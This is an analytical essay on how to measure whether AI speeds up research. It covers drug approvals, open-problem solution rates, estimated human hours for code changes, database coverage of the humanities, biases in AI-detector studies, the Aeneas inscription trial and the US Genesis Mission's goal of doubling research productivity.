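Shortening each drug's development time also raises the number of drugs approved each year only temporarily, by itself. Suppose 20 drugs enter this process every year and two of them eventually succeed. When the first AI-designed drugs are approved, older drugs are still finishing the 12-year process, so regulators approve four drugs a year for two and a half years. Once the older drugs have all finished, the rate returns to two a year. Patients have gained five drugs earlier than they would have.

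To raise the rate permanently, AI would have to help companies start more drugs or choose ones that are more likely to succeed. If it raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the field would produce twice as many drugs even if each took as long as before. The time to discovery for a single successful drug doesn't capture this effect, because it leaves out failures. A better study would follow every drug that entered trials in a given year, whether or not AI was used to develop it, and count how many of each kind had been approved after ten years. Rentosertib on its own can't show whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often, and it is well known partly because it has succeeded so far.

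### The age of a solved problem

Mathematics has a clearer finishing line, because a proof is either correct or not and a computer can often check it. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude, in November 2026. The problem had been open for 167 years, but that doesn't mean AI saved 167 years, or any other number that can be worked out from the problem's age. The time saved is

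time saved = date when people would have solved it without AI − date when they solved it with AI

AI saved about five years if mathematicians would otherwise have found a proof in 2031, and a century if they would have needed until 2126. If their chance of finding a proof without AI were the same every year, the average wait from now would be 50 years at a 2% chance and ten years at a 10% chance, however long the problem had already been open.

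A long record of failure suggests that the yearly chance of solving the problem was low. But that chance changes as mathematicians develop new methods, and a problem that was hopeless in 1900 may have been close to being solved by 2026. The 167 years also don't measure effort, because few people worked on the problem full-time for most of that period, and any modern proof can draw on mathematics that others developed in the meantime.

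Solved problems are also a selected group. Suppose a company sets its AI to work on 1,000 open problems, solves 20 and announces only those. Anyone who judges progress from the headlines will not see the 980 failures. The average age of the 20 solved problems, or the average time the AI took on them, doesn't show how it would do on a problem chosen at random. Companies may also prefer problems whose answers a computer can check, and journalists prefer famous ones.

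### A fixed list of open problems

A better measure starts with a list of open problems that someone fixes in advance, and counts the failures too:

solution rate = problems solved during the year / problems still open at the start of the year

Suppose a list has 200 problems and mathematicians solve four of them in the first year, a rate of 2%. In the second year, with better AI, they solve 12 of the remaining 196, or 6.1%, about triple the first year's rate. The age of the problems doesn't affect this calculation, and leaving failed attempts unreported doesn't inflate the result.

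Small numbers are a serious weakness. If solutions are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.9 to 13, so chance could just barely explain even a tripling. Solutions often aren't independent, since one new method may settle several related problems, and this makes the uncertainty larger. The seven Millennium Prize Problems, a well-known list fixed in 2000, are far too few to give a useful yearly rate.

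The rate also tends to fall as the easier problems are solved. Suppose 40 of the 200 problems each have a 10% chance of being solved in any year, and the other 160 are out of reach. Mathematicians would solve about four in the first year, a rate of 2%. After ten years, only about 14 of the 40 would be left, and the rate would be 0.8%, even though mathematicians were as capable as before. A steady rate on an ageing list can therefore be a sign of progress. Experts could help by grading the problems for difficulty before anyone tries AI on them.

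Changes in effort can have an even larger effect. Suppose mathematicians spend 100 person-years on the list in the first year and 300 in the second, and solve one problem per 25 person-years in both. They solve 12 problems in the second year instead of 4, but each person is no more productive. If the extra 200 person-years came from other parts of mathematics, the field as a whole may not be moving faster. Work by AI agents is different because it is part of the effect of AI. Even so, a company could spend heavily on computing for one month, solve a dozen problems and never do it again.

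People also choose which problems to work on. If AI is good at finding counterexamples, mathematicians may turn to conjectures they suspect are false, and all 12 solutions may come from one branch of the subject. Reporting the rate separately for each branch would show this. A famous list creates another difficulty, because an AI company gets more publicity for solving its problems than for solving equally hard ones elsewhere.

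The organizers of a list of open problems could measure how much the attention it attracts speeds up solutions. They would draw 400 problems at random from a large collection, publish 200 as the list, and keep their choice of the other 200 secret. If the published problems are solved faster, the difference is due to the attention. The secret half would better reflect the field's pace, but measuring AI's effect would still require a comparison with what people would have solved without it.

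A solution rate weights every problem equally, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts for no more than a minor result. It also requires a clear definition of "solved". An AI system might find a forgotten proof in an old journal, which would close the entry and save people some effort without adding any new mathematics. The organizers should decide in advance how to count such cases.

### How long a person would have taken

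Most research doesn't come as a list of problems, so for everyday work some researchers estimate how long a person would have needed to produce the same result without AI. Epoch AI did this for the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It collected 7,524 changes that the project accepted between April 2025 and June 2026, then focused on the 41 core contributors.

Epoch gave each change to three AI models and asked how many hours an experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would need to produce exactly that change. The models saw a description of the change, a sample of the code and the number of lines in each file. Epoch told them to consider the difficulty of the work as well as the length of the code, and to exclude meetings and waiting. It took the median estimate and divided the hours evenly between the days the contributor had worked on the change. It then added up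 each contributor's hours for each day.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with 12 or more hours of work | Days with 24 or more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch's headline comparison is between the first and last quarters, both of which are incomplete. The share of contributor-days containing more work than a person could do unaided in 24 hours rose from 2.0% in the first quarter to 8.2% in the last, a year later. But the 2.0% represents only two such days. Measured from the second quarter, the increase is almost twelvefold instead of fourfold. Either way, the share has clearly grown since the end of 2025.

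The size of the growth also depends on how accurately the models estimate time. Their estimates largely agreed on which changes were bigger, but for the typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the work would really have taken twice as long as the middle estimate, every day now listed at 12 hours would count as 24, and the share of such days would have risen by a factor of only 1.7, from 14.9% to 25.1%. A measure that counts days above a fixed limit is very sensitive to this kind of error.

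METR, which developed the method, had found that the models' estimates were within a factor of two to three of people's. But METR's models had full records of the work, while Epoch's had mainly the finished code, so METR's result may not apply to Epoch's estimates. Epoch tested 20 changes with more thorough reasoning, and then with access to all the code as well, and the estimates stayed almost the same. This shows that the models are consistent, but not that their estimates are accurate.

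The estimates can't be turned directly into a speedup, because Epoch doesn't know how long the contributors worked. The count also leaves out days when they worked but the project accepted nothing.

Epoch treats its figures as an upper limit on the time saved. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built things differently, like METR's academic with the website. A more extreme case is a spreadsheet that does a million calculations in a second. A person would need almost 2,800 hours to do them by hand at ten seconds each, but nobody would have tried without the spreadsheet.

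The time a person would need to produce a result depends on its form as well as on what it achieves. The first version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Five days later, a version of 76,000 lines appeared that proved the same theorem. If the time to write a proof by hand grows in proportion to its length, the first version would have taken a person more than 200 times as long as the second.

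## Why output in social science and the humanities is harder to count

Output in the social sciences and humanities is harder to count than patents, which patent offices list, or proofs, which a computer can check. Nobody keeps a complete list of what the world's historians, sociologists and philosophers produce. Much of their work appears in books, local languages or reports to governments, and the databases used in most studies of research output cover it poorly. Even with a complete list, scholars would often disagree about which works had advanced their field.

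### Books and local languages

Most counts of papers come from one of three databases. Clarivate sells access to Web of Science and Elsevier sells access to Scopus, and each company chooses which journals to include. OpenAlex, a free database from the non-profit OurResearch, includes almost everything it can find. *The 'Big Three' of Scientific Information* (Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado, 2026) reports that Scopus receives about 3,500 applications a year and accepts roughly one in six. Scopus requires abstracts in English and references in the Roman alphabet, which is easier for a physics journal than for a journal of Armenian history.

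Researchers need a more complete list of publications to find out what a database leaves out. Norway has one because its universities receive part of their funding according to what they publish. *A criteria-based assessment of the coverage of Scopus and Web of Science* (Aksnes and Sivertsen, 2018) looked for 45,972 Norwegian scholarly publications from 2015 and 2016 in the two commercial databases.

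| Norwegian publications | Share in Scopus | Share in Web of Science |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and health | 89% | 87% |
| Natural sciences and technology | 85% | 84% |
| Social sciences | 48% | 40% |
| Social sciences, English only | 67% | 57% |
| Humanities | 27% | 23% |
| Humanities, English only | 43% | 36% |
| Journal articles, all fields | 84% | 80% |
| Book chapters, all fields | 14% | 14% |

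Language explains part of the gap, but Scopus included fewer than half of even the English-language humanities publications. Many of the missing works are books or book chapters. The figures are ten years old and come from one country, so they are a better guide to the differences between fields than to today's exact coverage.

OpenAlex is also missing many publications in these fields. In *How well does OpenAlex cover the Flemish Social Sciences and Humanities?*, Vandewalle and Arhiliuc (2025) searched it for 146,680 publications by researchers at universities in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, and found half. OpenAlex had 68% of the journal articles, 18% of the book chapters and 9% of the monographs (scholarly books on a single subject). Vandewalle and Arhiliuc couldn't search by ISBN, the number that identifies a book, so the true figure for books may be higher.

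OpenAlex included 71% of the English-language publications from Flanders but only 8% of those in Dutch. Much of this gap arises because OpenAlex relies heavily on the DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register for a work. It included 97.5% of the Flanders publications that had a DOI, but only 1,452 of the 38,334 publications in Dutch had one.

For journals alone, OpenAlex is much larger than its rivals. It lists 7.4 million items in social science and the humanities from 2015 to 2024, while Web of Science lists 2.1 million. Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado found only 30% of OpenAlex's items from these fields in Web of Science, compared with 78% in the physical sciences and engineering. Some of the remaining 70% isn't valuable scholarship. The two researchers cite a check that found OpenAlex included more than a third of 400 "predatory" journals, which take authors' fees without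 proper peer review. Anyone counting papers has to choose between a list that leaves out a lot of real research and one that includes some junk.

Some of the missing work was never meant for an international audience. Donner, Stahlschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *By linking national scholarly infrastructures we can better understand the impact*, point out that much social research serves a particular town, country or region. They estimate that only 20% to 25% of Armenian research since 1991 has appeared in journals that Scopus or Web of Science covers. They also note that an international company would struggle to evaluate, for example, a Romanian-language archaeology journal in Moldova, which a panel of local experts can judge routinely. Sivertsen (2016), in *Patterns of internationalization and criteria for research assessment*, critically examines how evaluators often treat inclusion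 in one of the big databases as a sign of quality in itself.

### When coverage changes

Database coverage changes over time, and the lower the coverage, the more a change distorts the count. If Scopus added five percentage points of coverage in every field, its count of Norwegian publications would rise by 6% in the natural sciences and by 19% in the humanities, without any new research. A constant gap would do little harm to a study of AI. If Scopus always held 27% of humanities research, its count would still double when output doubled.

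In 2015, Web of Science launched an extra index for journals of regional importance and journals it was still evaluating. In Aksnes and Sivertsen's data, that index holds 9% of Norway's social science output but only 2% of its output in natural science and technology. Including it raises Web of Science's coverage of social science from about 31% to 40%. An analyst who didn't account for the new index could conclude that output had grown by 29% in social science and by about 2% in the natural sciences.

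OpenAlex has the same problem. It lists 8% fewer journal items for 2022 than for 2021, while the other two databases show growth of about 3%. Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado attribute such swings to changes in OpenAlex's sources. The share of Flemish publications with a DOI has also been rising, so the same amount of scholarship becomes more visible each year.

AI could also change coverage by helping people write in English. If a Flemish sociologist published ten pieces in Dutch, OpenAlex would list about one of them at the rates that Vandewalle and Arhiliuc found. If she used AI to write her next ten in English, it would list about seven. Her output would appear to have grown about sevenfold, although she had written no more than before. The real effect would be smaller, since Dutch publications are also more likely to be books. Still, when a study finds the largest gains among people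 who aren't native speakers of English, some of those gains could come from people moving their work to places that databases cover.

### Citations, patents and policy

Citations are no easier to count than publications. OpenAlex builds its citation counts from the reference lists of the works it holds. Of the peer-reviewed Flemish works that Web of Science leaves out, OpenAlex had 37%, and it had references for two-thirds of those. A citation in one of these works has at most about a one-in-four chance of being counted, compared with up to nine in ten for a citation in a work that Web of Science covers. A historian cited mostly in Dutch books will therefore seem to have little influence.

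Citations to books can also take a long time to appear. A historian who started a six-year book project when ChatGPT came out will finish it in late 2028, and other historians will need several more years to respond in books of their own. By then, the AI models used for the first book will be long out of date.

Patents don't help measure output in these fields, because a historian or sociologist rarely has anything to patent. Influence on policy may be more important than patents or citations, but it often leaves no record. An official might change a draft regulation after reading a study of school meals, but the regulation won't cite the study. A teacher who explains the causes of a war differently after reading a new history book won't usually write down why.

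### Unrecorded work and disputed work

Output in these fields is hard to count partly because the data leave some of it out, which better databases would fix. They wouldn't resolve the other problem, which is that experts disagree about whether some of the work that is easy to find is worth anything.

New editions of archive documents are hard to count mainly because they often go unrecorded. If a scholar transcribes and annotates the letters of a merchant family, the edition will probably appear as a book, which databases are likely to miss. But other scholars can check its accuracy by comparing a sample of pages with the original letters and counting the mistakes. If AI reads the handwriting and the editor finishes in two years instead of four, with no more mistakes per page, few historians would dispute that the speedup is 2.

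The value of a scholarly collection may become clear only long after it is made. Historians spent decades compiling digital collections of Latin inscriptions. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes how the company combined them into a dataset of more than 176,000 inscriptions and used it to train an AI model. A count of journal articles would have left out the collections.

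A reinterpretation of a historical event can be easy to count even when historians disagree about its value. In a 1961 book, the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders bore most of the responsibility for the First World War. The book caused a public controversy, so it was easy to find, and historians could check whether Fischer had quoted the documents correctly. But they disagreed about what the documents proved, and they still disagree about how to divide the responsibility between Germany and the other powers. If AI helped historians write ten books like this in the time one used to take, the output count would rise tenfold, but historians wouldn't agree on whether understanding of the war had improved at all.

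Policy evaluations can be hard to find and their value hard to judge. Suppose an economist finds that a training programme raises employment among its participants by three percentage points. Her report to the ministry may never enter a research database. Other economists can check the figure fairly easily by rerunning her calculations on the data, but they may still disagree about whether she chose a fair comparison group, whether the programme would work in another city, and whether three points are worth the cost. A finding of no effect might be the most valuable result if the government then stopped paying for the programme, but it would probably attract fewer citations.

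Better databases would therefore help a lot with editions, somewhat with policy evaluations and very little with reinterpretations.

### The natural sciences have these problems too

Natural scientists could object that none of these problems is unique to social science or the humanities. They also produce work that databases miss, such as software and data. Engineers publish many of their results at conferences, and the three main journal indexes of Web of Science cover only 66% of Norway's natural science and technology output. Chemists disagreed about whether the A-Lab robot had made 43 new compounds or none. Physicists have argued for about a century over what quantum mechanics implies about reality, although they agree on its predictions.

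Some social science is quite easy to check. In 2016, Colin Camerer and his colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals and found a significant effect in the original direction in 11 of them. Researchers can also rerun the code behind a paper on wages or voting, often within a day.

It is true that the difference is one of degree, but its size matters. To get from the Scopus count to Norway's full output, you would have to multiply by 1.2 in the natural sciences, 2.1 in the social sciences and 3.7 in the humanities. The larger the correction, the more the result depends on work that nobody has counted properly.

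Fields also differ in how much researchers agree on what evidence would settle a dispute. The chemists who argued about A-Lab mostly agreed that evidence such as better measurements of the samples would settle the question. Historians who disagree about the First World War have often read the same documents, and another archive may not change their minds. This difference also exists within disciplines. In this respect, a laboratory experiment in economics has more in common with chemistry than with a new theory of capitalism.

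### More papers but no better checking

The difficulty of counting output helps explain two results that seem to conflict. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest rise in papers, 59.8%, on SSRN, the archive for social science and law. But *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* reports a randomized trial in which AI gave social scientists no measurable advantage in checking published results.

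The findings of the archive study and the trial can both be true because they concern different work. The archive study counted manuscripts, which AI can make much quicker to write. The trial tested whether people could reproduce other researchers' results and find their mistakes. A sociologist might draft papers faster with AI but be no better at noticing an error in the data. Checking would then become a bottleneck, because 60% more manuscripts would take about 60% more hours to check.

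The 59.8% increase would be a very large effect if it came from writing alone. For people to produce that many more papers in the same working time, AI would have to cut the hours per paper by 37%. That is possible for a law essay but less likely for a survey that takes months to carry out. Authors may also have finished old drafts or spent more of their time on papers.

It's also possible that much of the rise isn't real, because the archive study dates adoption from an author's first flagged paper. The month before "adoption" can't contain a flagged paper, so it tends to have few papers, which makes the rise afterward look larger. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, worked out how large this bias can be.

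Take an author who posts one paper a month on average, and a detector that flags 20% of papers at random. In months without a flagged paper, the author averages only 0.8 papers. Output therefore seems to rise from 0.8 to 1, or by 25%, even though nothing has changed. If papers arrive at random and the detector flags a share p of them, the false result is

apparent output after adoption / apparent output before = 1 / (1 − p)

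Renault and colleagues then repeated the study with arXiv data, replacing the AI detector with rules unrelated to AI. The table shows their average estimates, converted to percentages.

| How they flagged papers | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| AI detector, as in the original study | 43% |
| The words "data", "paper" or "find" (average of three tests) | 45% |
| At random, 10% of papers | 17% |
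| At random, 20% of papers | 36% |
| At random, 30% of papers | 55% |
| AI detector, before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

The apparent productivity gain was as large for an ordinary word like "data" as for signs of AI, so a rise of this kind is hardly any evidence that AI had an effect. AI may still have had one, and Renault and colleagues don't argue that it had none.

Differences in how often the detector flags papers might also explain why social science appears to gain most. Flagging 30% of papers at random instead of 20% raised the false gain from 36% to 55%, almost as large a difference as that between arXiv (36.2%) and SSRN (59.8%) in the original study. If the detector flagged social science abstracts more often than physics abstracts, social scientists would seem to benefit more even if AI helped both groups equally. Renault and colleagues tested only arXiv, so this is only a possible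 explanation for SSRN's lead.

### Asking experts to compare

If counts are this unreliable, researchers could instead ask experts which work is better. They could give AI to a randomly chosen half of a group of historians and collect each person's best piece after two years. Other historians would then compare the pieces in pairs without knowing who wrote them or who used AI. This would come closer to measuring value gain than any count, and it could include book chapters, editions and work in any language the judges can read.

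The judges would often disagree. If their disagreements are independent, a larger panel helps:

reliability of the panel's average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the correlation between any two judges' scores. If r is 0.3, which would mean quite a lot of disagreement, three judges have a reliability of 0.56 and ten have 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

The formula fails when judges disagree because they belong to different schools of thought. Ten economic historians may prefer a book that ten cultural historians would reject, and adding ten more economic historians would only make the panel more confident. The organizers could recruit judges from several schools and report each school's verdict separately. If every school preferred the work done with AI, that would be strong evidence. If the verdicts differed, the average would depend mainly on who was on the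 panel.

It is also hard to hide who wrote something, because a specialist in a small field may recognize a colleague's argument. AI often makes writing smoother, and judges might reward the polish instead of the research. An editor could first rewrite every piece in the same plain style, but in some humanities work the writing is part of the achievement.

### Reproduction rates and impact case studies

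In quantitative social science, researchers can measure the reproduction rate, which is the share of papers whose results other people can obtain again from the same data. They could use it to correct a paper count. If AI raised the number of papers by 36% but the reproduction rate fell from 60% to 50%, the number of reproducible papers would rise by only 13%.

Adjusting paper counts by the reproduction rate would correct for an increase in careless papers, but not for an increase in correct but trivial ones. Researchers could even raise their reproduction rate by asking easier questions. The rate also has no obvious meaning for a reinterpretation of the First World War, because a reader can find every footnote accurate and still reject the argument.

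The UK's national research assessment, the Research Excellence Framework, tries to capture influence outside universities. In the 2021 round, a quarter of a department's score depended on impact, such as changes in policy, health or culture. Departments described their impact in case studies of up to five pages, which panels graded. Case studies can record uses of research that citation databases can't, such as in a government meeting or a museum exhibition.

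Case studies are unsuitable for measuring acceleration. The rules set their number mainly by the number of staff, so a department whose influence doubled would submit no more than before. Departments choose their best examples and have a financial reason to describe them favourably. In the 2021 round, the research could date back to 2000, so much of the impact came from work done long before today's AI.

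A less biased version would choose projects at random instead of starting from success stories. A funder could draw 200 projects from its records and ask independent investigators to find out what became of each. Repeating this for projects that began in different years would show whether influence was becoming more common or arriving sooner. It would be expensive, and it would still need some comparison to separate the effect of AI from that of other changes.

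### Historians and Latin inscriptions

Experiments on single tasks avoid many of these problems, because the experimenters can choose work with a known answer. The best-known example from the humanities is a test of Aeneas, an AI model that Google DeepMind trained on Latin inscriptions. These inscriptions are often broken or worn, so Aeneas suggests the missing letters. It also estimates the text's date and province of origin, and lists other inscriptions with similar wording or a similar origin.

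Google DeepMind invited 23 historians to restore, date and place inscriptions from a set of 60. The historians did each task first on their own, then with either parallels from the Aeneas model or the parallels plus the model's predictions. They did best overall when they had both parallels and predictions. Evans (2025), in *AI for the ancient world*, adds that the participants ranged from master's students to professors and worked under a time limit. They found the parallels useful as a starting point in 90% of cases, and their confidence in key tasks rose by 44%.

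The historians also became significantly more accurate and faster with Aeneas, according to Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*. *Contextualizing Ancient Texts with Generative Neural Networks* (Assael, Sommerschield et al., 2025), the *Nature* paper on the experiment, reports that the historians' dates were off by an average of 31 years when they worked alone and 14 years when they used Aeneas. The model alone was off by 13 years, so on average the historians did not improve its accuracy on this task.

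The gain in speed is hard to interpret because the historians used Aeneas on their second attempt at each inscription. A historian will probably be quicker and more accurate the second time, even without AI. The experimenters could have measured this effect by asking some of the historians to make their second attempt without Aeneas. The problem is smaller for dating, because a second look alone seems unlikely to halve the error. The rise in confidence is weaker evidence, since people can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

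The test also rewards agreement with earlier historians, because the "correct" dates are the ranges they assigned. That is reasonable for inscriptions with a well-established date, but it wouldn't work for the most interesting cases, where experts disagree.

Google DeepMind tried Aeneas on the *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, an inscription in which the emperor Augustus lists his own achievements. Aeneas gave two possible periods for its composition, around 10 to 1 BCE and, more likely, between 10 and 20 CE. These match the two main views that historians already held, so the result is a useful summary of the dispute but doesn't settle it. Aeneas also found that the inscription resembles Roman legal documents in ways historians hadn't noted before, according to Science News. A database could easily record that finding, but historians will have to decide how much it matters.

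Evans, a historian at Macquarie University who was not part of the project, expects Aeneas to speed up preliminary work dramatically but not to do "the actual research". He thinks the restored text has the least practical value, because a plausible guess can mislead people. For gaps of up to ten characters, the right restoration was among the model's top 20 suggestions 73% of the time, so a historian still has a lot of choosing to do.

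The share of a project's time spent on preliminary work limits the overall speedup. If searching for parallels takes up 20% of a project and Aeneas makes it instant, the whole project is at most 1.25 times as fast. Historians may instead use the saved time to look at a wider range of inscriptions, as Evans suggests, and this would improve the quality of their work rather than its speed.

A new edition of inscriptions would be a good setting for a follow-up experiment. The editors could randomly choose which inscriptions to study with Aeneas and record the hours they spend on each. Specialists could then check the entries against the stones without knowing which ones had involved AI.

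## Comparing acceleration between fields

An experiment with inscriptions can show how much AI speeds up one kind of historical work, but not whether historians gain more from AI than chemists do. To compare the two fields, researchers would need figures measured at the same level, over the same period, and for the same AI tools, with the same definition of AI use. They would also need to know what share of each field's output the figures cover.

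The level matters because gains on single tasks tend to be larger than gains across a whole field. If programmers report how much faster they finish tasks and biologists report how much faster their field is moving, programming will seem to have accelerated more even if AI helps both equally. The period matters because AI models change quickly. On arXiv, the number of astrophysics papers grew about twice as fast as the number of mathematics papers in 2025, but only about a third as fast in 2026. The definition of use matters because "AI" can mean a chatbot that corrects a sociologist's English or a program that classifies galaxies for an astronomer. A study that counts only one of these will miss fields that rely on the other.

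The table shows checks of four studies that cover several fields. The last row contains a comparison readers might be tempted to make between two separate studies.

| Comparison | Level | Period | AI tools and definition of use | Share of output captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusumegi and colleagues, three preprint archives | Same: papers per author | Same | One text detector, which may flag some fields more often | Unknown |
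| Hao and colleagues, six natural sciences | Same: papers per scientist | Same | One classifier, but very different tools | Unknown |
| Contaldi, fields on arXiv | Same: papers per field | Same | No direct measure of use | Unknown |
| Wang and colleagues, 150 fields on arXiv | Same: revisions per paper | Same | Same AI feedback, sent at random | Most revisions, but an unknown share of progress |
| METR's first trial and Hill and Stein's AlphaFold study | Tasks in one, a field in the other | Early 2025 in one, 2017 to 2024 in the other | Coding assistants in one, protein predictions in the other | High in both, but for different kinds of output |

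None of these comparisons meets all the conditions. The feedback experiment comes closest, but it had only about 200 papers per field on average. Each half of a typical field produced four or five revisions, far too few to show in which fields the feedback helped most.

### Output that nobody counts

The share of output captured is the hardest condition to meet, and it can change the answer a lot. If c is the share of a field's value that the counts captured before AI, then

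true gain = c × growth of counted output + (1 − c) × growth of uncounted output

Suppose counted output rises 1.6-fold in both physics and history, while uncounted output rises 1.1-fold in both. If the counts capture 80% of the value in physics, the true gain is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 1.5. If they capture only 30% in history, the true gain is 0.3 × 1.6 + 0.7 × 1.1 = 1.25. The two gains would look equal if judged by the counts alone.

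Uncounted output could also grow faster than counted output. For example, AI might mainly help historians produce digital editions and datasets, which databases of journal articles leave out. The table shows this case by swapping the two growth rates.

| | Counted output ×1.6, uncounted ×1.1 | Counted output ×1.1, uncounted ×1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain according to the counts, both fields | 1.6 | 1.1 |
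| True gain in physics (80% captured) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| True gain in history (30% captured) | 1.25 | 1.45 |

The counts now understate the gain in both fields, and history has gained more than physics instead of less. When coverage is low, a field's count could therefore be far from its true gain, but we can't tell from the coverage alone whether it is too high or too low.

When nobody knows how fast uncounted output has grown, researchers can still report a range for the total gain. If counted output rose 1.6-fold and uncounted output grew by anywhere from nothing to double, the true gain is between 1.48-fold and 1.68-fold in physics and between 1.18-fold and 1.88-fold in history. The physics range lies inside the history range, so the data wouldn't show which field gained more.

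The value of c is uncertain. The example's 80% and 30% are close to the shares of Norwegian natural science and humanities publications that Scopus covers, but c is a share of value, not of publications. It also has to be the share from before AI. In the example's first version, counted work grows from 30% to 38% of the value of history, so measuring coverage afterwards would give counted work too much weight.

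Even with complete records, researchers would still have to choose which kind of output to compare. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants funded by National Institutes of Health* (Zheng et al., 2026) examined the results of spending by the NIH, the US medical research agency. The agency's grants to universities did better at producing papers and citations, while research by its own staff led more effectively to clinical impact. If the ranking can reverse depending on the output within one agency's biomedical research, it could easily do so between chemistry and economics.

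### Why one field seems to gain more

Suppose a study finds that counted output has grown by 30% in geology and 12% in sociology because of AI. AI may help geologists more, geologists may use it more, or their extra work may be easier to count. The table shows how each explanation could produce these figures, assuming that people who don't use AI produce as much as before.

| Explanation | Geologists | Sociologists | Data that would support it |
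|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps geologists more | Half use AI and produce 60% more | Half use AI and produce 24% more | A larger gain for geologists when both fields get the same tools at random |
| Geologists use AI more | Half use AI and produce 60% more | A fifth use AI and produce 60% more | Usage records for both fields, with one definition of use |
| Geologists' output is easier to count | Half use AI and produce 60% more | The same, but databases miss most of the extra work | Full lists of both fields' output before and after |

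In the last case, sociologists might produce 100 works a year, and a database might include 50 of them. If AI adds 30 works but only six of them enter the database, the database's count rises from 50 to 56.

The explanations can all be partly true, and how much people use AI depends on how much it helps them. Sociologists may use it less because they have tried it and found it unhelpful, or because nobody has paid for their licences. Usage records alone can't distinguish between these reasons. A university could offer free licences and training to a random half of its sociologists and measure how much the new users gain. If they produce 60% more, lack of access was holding the field back. If they gain very little, the others probably had good reason not to use it.

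There are good reasons to expect AI to help some fields less than others. In *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, points out that AlphaFold learned from data that scientists had built up over decades, and that many fields have nothing similar. The think tank IFP says some fields also lack the instruments they would need for AI-assisted discovery. Neither point shows how much less AI will help these fields.

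### The goal of doubling American research

The US government has nevertheless set a single target for all of them. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which is building a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. Its goal, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* website, is to double the productivity and impact of American research and innovation within a decade.

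Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7.2% a year, but the baseline is unclear. The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), contains neither the doubling goal nor a baseline. The mission's director, Darío Gil, stated the goal to Congress in *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil* (2025), but gave no metric or baseline. Individual projects seem to face a stricter standard. Slides from a training course at Argonne National Laboratory (2026) list "grand promises without quantitative Phase I baselines", apparently as a weakness in proposals.

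A baseline would need to include the trend in research productivity as well as its current level. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that US research productivity has stalled, with spending and staff growing faster than results. Suppose productivity would fall by 3% a year without AI. After ten years it would be at 74% of its starting level, so AI would have to raise it 2.7-fold to reach twice the starting level. If the goal is instead to double what productivity would have been without AI, productivity only needs to reach about 1.5 times the starting level, but confirming that twofold acceleration would require estimating the counterfactual.

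The goal also covers a lot of research that the government can't easily observe. Gil told Congress that the private sector carries out nearly 70% of the country's research and development, which costs about a trillion dollars a year. If productivity doubled in the other 30% but rose only 1.2-fold in the private sector, national productivity would rise 1.44-fold, taking spending as a rough measure of value.

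### What officials and universities would measure

At a House hearing in June 2026, a congressman asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright how his department would measure the doubling. Wright suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery, or at whether the country gets $2 trillion worth of research progress for $1 trillion (Zhang, 2026, *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*).

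Drug discovery is only a small part of research, and its measured speed depends heavily on the start and end points chosen. The $2 trillion test fits the goal better because it concerns the value of research rather than the number of papers. But it requires putting a price on progress in fields as different as fusion and cancer research, and economists have no agreed way to do that. FAS's *Estimating the U.S. Government’s Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development* lists open questions on this subject that researchers "might one day seek to answer".

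According to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*, Gil described a different priority, creating advanced AI models tailored to science, as one of the most important outcomes. These models are tools, so building them doesn't show that research has become more productive.

The figures the Department of Energy has publicized so far mostly describe activity. *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), published for the mission's first anniversary, highlighted 297 research projects at 369 institutions and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners. The executive order requires a yearly report on outcomes, including "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". The department could satisfy that requirement by listing achievements, without comparing them to what the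 same researchers would have achieved otherwise.

University leaders and philanthropists discussed the question in February 2026 at a summit with more than 400 participants. The Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) records strong agreement that counts of papers and citations are poor measures of productivity. Participants wanted to measure impact instead, and suggested:

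- new research capabilities and validated models
- the use of research by industry and other institutions
- the quality of PhD graduates
- the time from a discovery to its practical impact, which they put at about 20 years
- the rate of progress on the mission's list of national challenges

They also wanted credit for failed experiments that produce useful data, and "fuzzy" metrics that would be harder to game. They accepted that impact means different things in different fields. These suggestions might well improve decisions about grants, but they make it harder to tell whether American research as a whole has doubled its productivity, because someone would still have to decide how much a better-trained chemist is worth relative to a new battery.

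Progress on the national challenges may be less concrete than it sounds, because the list changes. The executive order requires the department to update the list every year, and it has already grown from 26 challenges to 33. If officials add challenges that AI can help with and drop those where it can't, the measured rate of progress will rise even if research is no faster. The department could avoid this by reporting progress on the original 26 separately for the whole decade.

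IFP wanted the department to choose fewer than 26 challenges and set a measurable outcome for each. The nuclear energy challenge already has one, which is to make reactor schedules twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. An outsider could check such a target against past projects. But it would only measure progress in nuclear energy, and the department couldn't add it to a target for materials science to get a national total.

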